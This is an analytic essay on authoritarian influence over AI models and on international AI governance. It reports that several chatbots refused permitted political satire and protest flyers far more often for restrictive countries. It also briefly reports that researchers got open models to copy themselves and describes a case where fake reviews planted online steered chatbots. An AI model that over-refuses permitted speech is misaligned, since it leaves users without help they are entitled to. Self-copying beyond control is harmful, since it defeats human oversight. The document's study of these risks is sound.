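Some developers try to keep state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a model's developers filtered Russian-language text by topic because Russian law suppresses one side of some debates. For example, Russia penalises public statements about gay rights that depart from the official position. Filtering can remove some of the official view, but the data will still lack what people were afraid to write.

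### Caution about repressive governments

A foreign developer can also spread a ruler's limits by making a model cautious. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten commercial models from six companies, including one of Meta's models. The Board is an independent body that rules on what Meta may remove from its platforms. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the research.

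The Board chose five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026 its researchers sent seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each place. The researchers wrote in English and connected from Australia. They repeated every request five times and got 13,524 usable answers.

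Two of the requests asked for political criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these when they concerned the permissive places and 34% when they concerned the restrictive ones. The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
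| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board uses the term "censorship-by-proxy" because a model may apply one country's restrictions to users in another. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet for flyers against political leaders, it made every one against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused every one against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. In some refusals, it cited a rule against criticising any political leader.

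The test does not fully support the Board's claim about users in other countries. The Board warns that people in Brisbane might not get help with a protest against events in China. But the flyer request placed the protest in the country concerned and did not indicate that the user was in Australia. A model could reasonably have taken the user for someone in Bangkok who risked prison. The limerick request is a better test, since people in any country might want a limerick. Most models refused it less often than the flyer request.

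The models also don't simply copy each country's laws. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama made every flyer requested against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Taiwan has no such restrictions in force, but Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of the critical requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The Board's breakdown for Taiwan contradicts its other figures for several models, apparently because it mixes up some labels, but the Claude Sonnet figures agree. A loose association of certain subjects with sensitivity would explain these results better than knowledge of the law.

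A model can advise against protesting without approving of the government. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of similar answers about the permissive places. A dictator still gains from such advice, and he may not mind a foreign chatbot calling him a tyrant if it also discourages people from protesting.

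Post-training is a plausible cause of the refusals. Google's two Gemini models behaved very differently, and Grok refused none of the critical requests, so training on the world's writing does not make refusal inevitable. Unless developers disclose how they trained these models, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies wanted to protect users, avoid trouble with governments or stay out of politics. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* suggests that inadequate checking could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

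### What travels with a model's weights

If a Brazilian firm runs DeepSeek on its own computers, its users escape DeepSeek's filters but not the limits trained into its weights.

In the Board's test, two DeepSeek models still usually favoured the Chinese side when researchers ran them on Google's cloud with the additional safety filters switched off. The researchers asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether Chinese leaders and institutions were doing a good job, deserved support or gave people good reason to protest. DeepSeek V3.2 favoured the Chinese side in all 60 of its answers and R1 in 84% of its 56, compared with 2% of 60 for Grok 4 Fast. R1 did not favour every government, since only 2% of its answers about Turkey were favourable.

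This slant does not depend much on the user's language, unlike the slant that American models pick up from Chinese text. Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Some of its English answers used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". A user in Nairobi or Manchester who asks in English could therefore get the Chinese government's position.

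Nobody can count all the foreign users of Chinese open-weight models, because people can copy the weights and run them privately. Download figures miss those copies and include files that nobody ever used. Users may not know which model they have, because a product may show only the name of the local company that built it. Russian businesses, for example, build on Qwen and DeepSeek, and a version of Singapore's SEA-LION is based on a model from Alibaba.

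Retraining can remove many of the limits, as independent groups showed when they set out to do so with R1. But a company that adapts a model to answer questions about insurance has no reason to spend money changing the model's answers about Xi Jinping, and may never test them.

Adapting a model to a country's language may not change its political answers as expected. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared four open models built on the same base but trained for different language communities. They asked the models about ten disputed claims about Russia's war in Ukraine. When the questions were in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russians rejected it most firmly. The shared base was not Chinese, so this is only indirect evidence about DeepSeek or Qwen. But it suggests that a government should test an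 adapted model's political answers in every language its citizens use.

Open weights spread a model's political limits to other countries without giving the state where it was developed any information in return. DeepSeek can keep records of what people type into its own chatbot, but it can't see what they type into a private copy in Brazil. A ruler who wanted to monitor foreigners would prefer them to use the hosted service, while one who mainly wanted to spread his version of history might prefer free downloads.

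### Intended influence and by-products

The best evidence of intent comes from Russia. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under sanctions for its influence operations. The documents described "Project 2026", a plan for media outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites resembling Wikipedia. According to beSpacific's *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality*, the aim was to shape how people and chatbots understand political issues.

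The leak documents the agency's plans but not its results. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. A contractor could show his clients a screenshot of a chatbot repeating his story as evidence of success, even if he had to ask the question 50 times to get it. The Kremlin then has the same problem with its propagandists that Beijing has with provincial governors, because the people who report the results benefit when those results look good.

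Much of China's influence on AI users abroad looks like a by-product of domestic policy. The government scripts newspaper articles mainly to influence its own citizens, and Waight and colleagues believe that the articles' effect on AI has so far been "indirect and unintentional". Chinese companies train political limits into the weights of their open-weight models to pass China's own tests. Making a second version for foreigners would cost money and might annoy officials at home.

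The evidence of intent is strongest for the Russian sites, but their measured effects are often small. The larger effects of Chinese media and models may be largely accidental, though they could become deliberate if Chinese officials start to value them. The Chinese government already pays for thousands of free articles, and for little extra money it could have some of them written for foreign models, in more languages.

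### When a government reads its own claims

Propaganda in training data can also mislead the government that wrote it. Suppose a ministry in Beijing wants to know whether a rural policy is popular, and thinks the chances are even. It consults a source that would report that the policy is popular 90% of the time if it were, and 30% of the time if it were not. A favourable report raises the ministry's estimate to 75%, and three such reports from independent sources would raise it to 96%.

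But if the ministry asks three AI models that all learned from the same newspaper article, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the article alone. If the propaganda department would have ordered that article whether or not farmers liked the policy, the estimate should stay at 50%. Officials who consult the models may not know the article exists, so they could mistake three copies of their own government's claim for three outside opinions.

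No government is known to have made a serious mistake in this way. The experiments by Waight and colleagues also concerned leaders, institutions and the political system, not whether farmers in a particular province were content. A model that summarises letters from those farmers depends less on the newspapers in its training data than one that answers without the letters. The danger is greatest for broad questions, such as whether the public trusts the Party, because state media have written a great deal about them and critics inside China have published little.

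An official could reduce the problem by asking in English, since every current model that Messing tested was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. This would help less with DeepSeek, which favoured China in both languages. The best outside opinion would come from a foreign model answering in a foreign language, but the ministry would have to send its questions to a foreign company or run the model itself. A foreign model may also know little about conditions in a Chinese county.

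Unlike other developers, the government knows which articles it scripted, so it could remove them and obvious copies before training a private model for the leadership. But somebody would have to decide which of the state's other statements were untrue, and an engineer who listed the leader's own speeches would take a considerable risk. The training data would also still lack the posts that censors deleted and the complaints that people never wrote.

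Local officials could plant claims online for the central government's AI to find. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes an investigation by Chinese state television that used a commercial tool to fill the internet with fake reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker, the Apollo-9. Within hours, chatbots were recommending it. Such tools cost about $520 to $4,765 for three months. A county chief could afford one and use it to spread praise for his handling of a land dispute. If officials in Beijing relied on a chatbot that searched the web, they might mistake his claims for the villagers' opinions.

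## What authoritarian governments seek in international AI rules

Governments that limit what AI may say at home also negotiate international AI rules. A ruler with these information problems can safely promise that humans will stay in control of AI, provided he is among those who control it. We would expect him to oppose rules that let foreigners decide what a chatbot may tell his subjects, or that expose failures he would rather hide, and to favor vague wording that his own regulators can interpret as they please. China's and Russia's proposals mostly fit this prediction, though such texts show only what a government is willing to say in public.

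### What China has proposed

Xi Jinping announced China's position in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative. Under the initiative, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. The initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in other countries' social systems. China seems to have kept this position, since it submitted the same text to a UN panel on science and technology two years later (China, 2025).

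China's foreign ministry published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which has 13 points, many of them about data, computing power and help for poorer countries. Its aims include "respecting national sovereignty" and "ensuring safety and controllability". It calls on countries to share information about AI risks and to invest in interpretability, meaning methods for finding out why a model produces a particular output. It does not mention human rights or call for AI to be truthful, though it includes a promise to carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact, which contains commitments on human rights.

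China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on the same day it published the plan. Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said that the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* describes the proposal as letting each member develop AI in line with its own circumstances.

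Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections, also signed. Iran and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), refers to human rights only indirectly, through the purposes of the UN Charter.

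Members may have joined for reasons that have little to do with politics. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technology among the organization's objectives. The day after the signing, China announced a separate plan for international cooperation that would supply more data and improve access to computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). A government that can't buy enough chips might sign up for these benefits and pay little attention to the wording on sovereignty.

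### Control of AI and of weapons

China's most detailed statement on dangerous AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 released in September 2025. It covers nearly 30 risks. One passage describes AI making a sudden leap in intelligence, acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power, "vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The framework's principles require that "humans retain the final decision-making authority" (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Its suggested safeguards include circuit breakers and a one-click control for extreme situations.

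Any ruler could accept these principles. One who fears that a trusted deputy might turn on him has his own reasons to want an off switch for AI, and to keep terrorists from learning to make weapons. The framework warns that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material about them out of training data. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

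Agreement is harder on other weapons, because a ruler who doubts that his soldiers will fire on a crowd may want machines that need no soldiers. Most governments support some action on autonomous weapons, and 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on them (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Russia voted against the Assembly's resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024.

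### Rights that cost nothing to endorse

Authoritarian governments often accept human rights language in international AI rules. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States. It called on countries to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China and Russia let it pass without a vote.

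In November 2026 Russia submitted its own draft on AI to a committee of the Assembly, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. According to Kommersant, the draft requires governments to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. North Korea's support shows that a government risks little by endorsing such a requirement when nobody can enforce it. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov presented the draft as a way for countries to build a digital future without certain states and corporations dictating to them. Like the earlier American resolution, the draft leaves out military AI.

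The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. The vote did not divide supporters of human rights from opponents. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies, and the European Union objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before its discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour, while Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the UN's next dialogue on AI.

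Governments would divide more clearly over a rule specific enough to test, such as one requiring chatbots to help people criticise their own government as readily as any other. The Chinese models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues would fail, and so would some American models that refused to make flyers against certain foreign leaders in the Oversight Board's test. Political neutrality would be just as hard to agree on. China's and Russia's rules both tie AI to official values, so neither government could promise neutrality without changing those rules.

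Privacy rules are easier to agree on as long as they limit only companies and criminals. The Action Plan asks countries to protect personal privacy, and a ruler can do that while keeping access to everyone's conversations. He could not accept a rule requiring the police to get an independent judge's permission to read them.

An international promise of truthful AI would be particularly awkward for an authoritarian ruler because it would cover the public chatbot, which might then have to describe the killings at Tiananmen Square. He badly needs the truth from his own AI adviser, but he can order that privately, without a treaty. The 2023 initiative avoids this difficulty by treating falsehood mainly as something foreigners spread. It condemns false information in the same sentence as interference in other countries' affairs, and sets no requirements for what a government's AI tells its own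 citizens.

### One word for safety and security

Some apparent agreement may be a product of translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", including the "security" in "national security". It appears twice in the title of the Standardization Administration of China's national standard for chatbots, and American translators rendered it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". A Chinese official who supports AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that helps terrorists, a leak of personal data or a joke about Xi, while his American counterpart will probably think only of the first two.

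Chinese experts openly link these meanings. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that Framework 2.0 protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to Jiang. The framework also lists the risk that AI may upset conventional views on employment, childbirth and education. Few safety researchers elsewhere would group changing views on childbirth with loss of control over AI.

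"Controllable" is similarly broad. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written by Li Qiang and published by the Beijing security research centre, found no established definition in Chinese of losing control of AI. It proposed that people have lost control when a system does not pursue the goals they intended, or when they cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Most Western researchers could accept that definition. But the glossary also lists relevant measures from the framework, including guardrails that block unwanted output to keep content controllable and compliant. By this standard, a chatbot answering a banned question is also a minor loss of control.

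Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has overall control of an armed group if it pays or equips the group and helps plan its operations. It has effective control of a particular act only if it ordered that act. In the case of the county chief who uses AI to draft his reports, Beijing has something like overall control if it approved the model and set its rules, but the chief has effective control when he tells the model to leave out the land seizures. Beijing is deceived even though humans are in control throughout, so a treaty that requires human control would not help the leadership with this problem unless it specified which humans must have that control.

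The framework calls for "value alignment" without specifying whose values it means. The 2023 initiative lists the common values of all humanity as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Democracy and freedom are also among the core socialist values, so a Chinese company could train a model on the Party's interpretation of both and claim to satisfy the international text. Elected governments also use broad language, because diplomats need phrases that every signatory can accept. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is inspired by the principle of welfare and happiness for all.

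### Fear as a reason to cooperate

An authoritarian government could be a sincere partner on AI safety purely out of self-interest. If AI escaped human control, the Chinese Communist Party would lose power along with everyone else. Sheehan and Singer see this fear in Framework 2.0. A dictator may have more reason to worry than an elected leader if Harari is right that an AI needs to manipulate only one person to take over a dictatorship. A dictator would also gain from foreign research on detecting hidden loyalties and flattery in AI, because a method that works on an American model may well work on the dictator's own.

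The framework's intended audience makes its warnings more credible. Sheehan and Singer think it is written mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, which would have been a better place to impress foreigners. The first version had also already led to technical standards inside China.

Chinese scientists have also taken public positions on these dangers. In March 2024 Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a statement in Beijing. The statement opposed AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, or that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. According to ITHome (2025), the three men also attended a session in Shanghai in July 2025 at which Chinese research institutes released an updated set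 of safety commitments for companies. The update added a commitment to guard against the risks of the most advanced AI. The first Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities agreed in 2025, had contributors from China and the United States. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

Some of the research reflects badly on Chinese companies. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves when researchers gave them suitable tools and told them to do it. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Nobody seems to have stopped the team from publishing, even though the Chinese model had the worse result. Findings about this kind of danger do not embarrass the Party the way a study of Chinese public opinion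 might.

But scientists do not make Chinese policy, and the framework is only guidance. The requirements companies must meet before releasing a model are better evidence of the government's priorities. The national standard for chatbots requires tests for subversion but not for self-copying or biological weapons. Sheehan and Singer write that controlling political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. They also judge that China lags behind the United States in testing for the most serious dangers, and that the Chinese government still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

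On present evidence, China's fear of uncontrollable AI is probably real but has influenced its rules much less than its fear of uncontrolled speech. That could change quickly. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a new scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scale into a formal standard. A requirement to test advanced models for self-copying, with the power to delay a release, would be far stronger evidence of commitment than another joint declaration.

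### Whether "national values" gives censors a licence

Critics of the sovereignty principle can argue that it obliges foreign companies to censor. If an American company's chatbot helps a user in Vietnam write an essay against one-party rule, the company may break the country's ban on propaganda against the state. Under the 2023 initiative, the company would also violate an international principle. An employee who wanted the company to resist a government demand would then find it harder to argue that the demand was improper. If the new organization in Shanghai wrote the same principle into its guidelines, officials in dozens of countries could cite it.

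The word "national" adds to the problem because a government that imprisons its critics cannot easily find out what its people value. It can only align AI with what it has told them to say, though the result may look like respect for a different culture. The Action Plan calls for protecting the diversity of "human civilization". That can mean a model that understands Tibetan poetry, but an official could also use the phrase to defend a model that will not discuss why Tibetans protest.

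The principle also has honest uses. Most leading models come from two countries, and people elsewhere may reasonably want AI that knows their language and obeys laws they had some part in making. Cuba argued at the UN that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules, EconoTimes reports. People in Brazil or Indonesia could agree without wanting to silence anyone. Democracies also expect foreign companies to obey national laws on speech, as Germany does with its ban on denying the Holocaust. But Germans can campaign against that law and challenge it in an independent court, while a Vietnamese citizen who thinks her government has misrepresented the nation's values can't safely do either.

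It is uncertain how much harm the wording does. China restricted its chatbots before it had any international endorsement, and it can block foreign services that refuse to comply, so it would probably behave the same way without the initiative. The principle may matter more to a small state that cannot realistically block a popular chatbot and has to persuade the company instead. The new organization is only a few months old, and no company is yet known to have changed a model because of it.

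### Would a government admit an AI accident?

Countries that agree to prevent the same disasters still need to know when one has nearly happened. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Communist Party's Central Party School, compares a severe AI accident to Chernobyl. Weng calls for more transparency about algorithms, data and how people interact with AI, partly because responsibility for an accident is hard to establish.

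Secrecy contributed to the disaster at Chernobyl. In 1983, Soviet engineers noticed a dangerous flaw in the control rods of the type of reactor used there, but the plant's operating instructions did not warn staff about it. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Later that year, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed on a convention that requires early warning of nuclear accidents. If an AI model copied itself to a hidden server, there would be no radiation to alert other countries.

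A national government can report only what it knows. Suppose that a country has a 20% chance of a dangerous AI accident each year, and that news of an accident must pass from a company to the province, from the province to the ministry, and from the ministry to foreigners. If each of the three passes on 90% of such news, foreigners will hear of 73% of accidents, and after a year without a report they can lower their estimate of the chance that one happened from 20% to 6%. If each passes on only half, foreigners will hear of one accident in eight, and a year without a report would lower their estimate only to 18%. Even if the ministry then began reporting everything it heard, foreigners would learn of only one accident in four, because the company and the province would have hidden the rest from the ministry.

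China requires chatbot companies to report illegal content to the authorities, and since November 2025 network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But a 2021 regulation forbids anyone to give details of an undisclosed software flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. Late that year an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. A Chinese company that discovered dangerous behaviour in an AI model would have good reason to tell the government first and let it decide who else should know.

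There is little evidence on how China counts AI accidents. In its 2024 report on AI risks, *人工智能风险治理报告（2024年）*, the state research institute CAICT used a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 123 significant incidents of AI misuse worldwide in 2023, nearly 20 times as many as in 2013. Stanford's count relies on a database of mostly published reports, so it would miss any accident that Chinese censors kept out of the news, and so would a Chinese official reading CAICT's report. CAICT's use of Stanford's figure is weak evidence that China has no better records, since CAICT wanted a worldwide total and the authorities may keep a private list.

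Democracies also hide accidents. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report for fear of losing nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the public could not read it for 30 years. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole details of its technology. The company told its staff and board but not the public or the police, and the New York Times revealed the theft in 2024. The European Union now requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but the regulators don't have to publish the reports. A free press makes concealment more likely to fail, though this can take decades.

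Some checks depend less on anyone's honesty. Foreign researchers can test open-weight models themselves. For other models, the Action Plan suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which could spare developers from repeating tests in every country. The platforms' usefulness would depend largely on whether they kept political content separate from physical danger. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 questions, of which 900 concern forbidden speech and 100 concern biological weapons. A model that handles all the speech questions correctly but fails half of the weapons questions would score 95%. A foreign regulator who accepted that score as evidence about weapons would be relying mostly on censorship results.

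With separate scores, an authoritarian government might agree to report accidents involving weapons or AI systems that copy themselves, since neither would reveal what its people think of it. It would be far less willing to report that a police system had hidden unrest from the leadership for months, or that an AI adviser had told the ruler his war was popular. The government might not have noticed the failure, and if it had, reporting it would reveal the government's weakness and its citizens' anger. Without such reports, developers in other countries would keep selling systems with the same fault.
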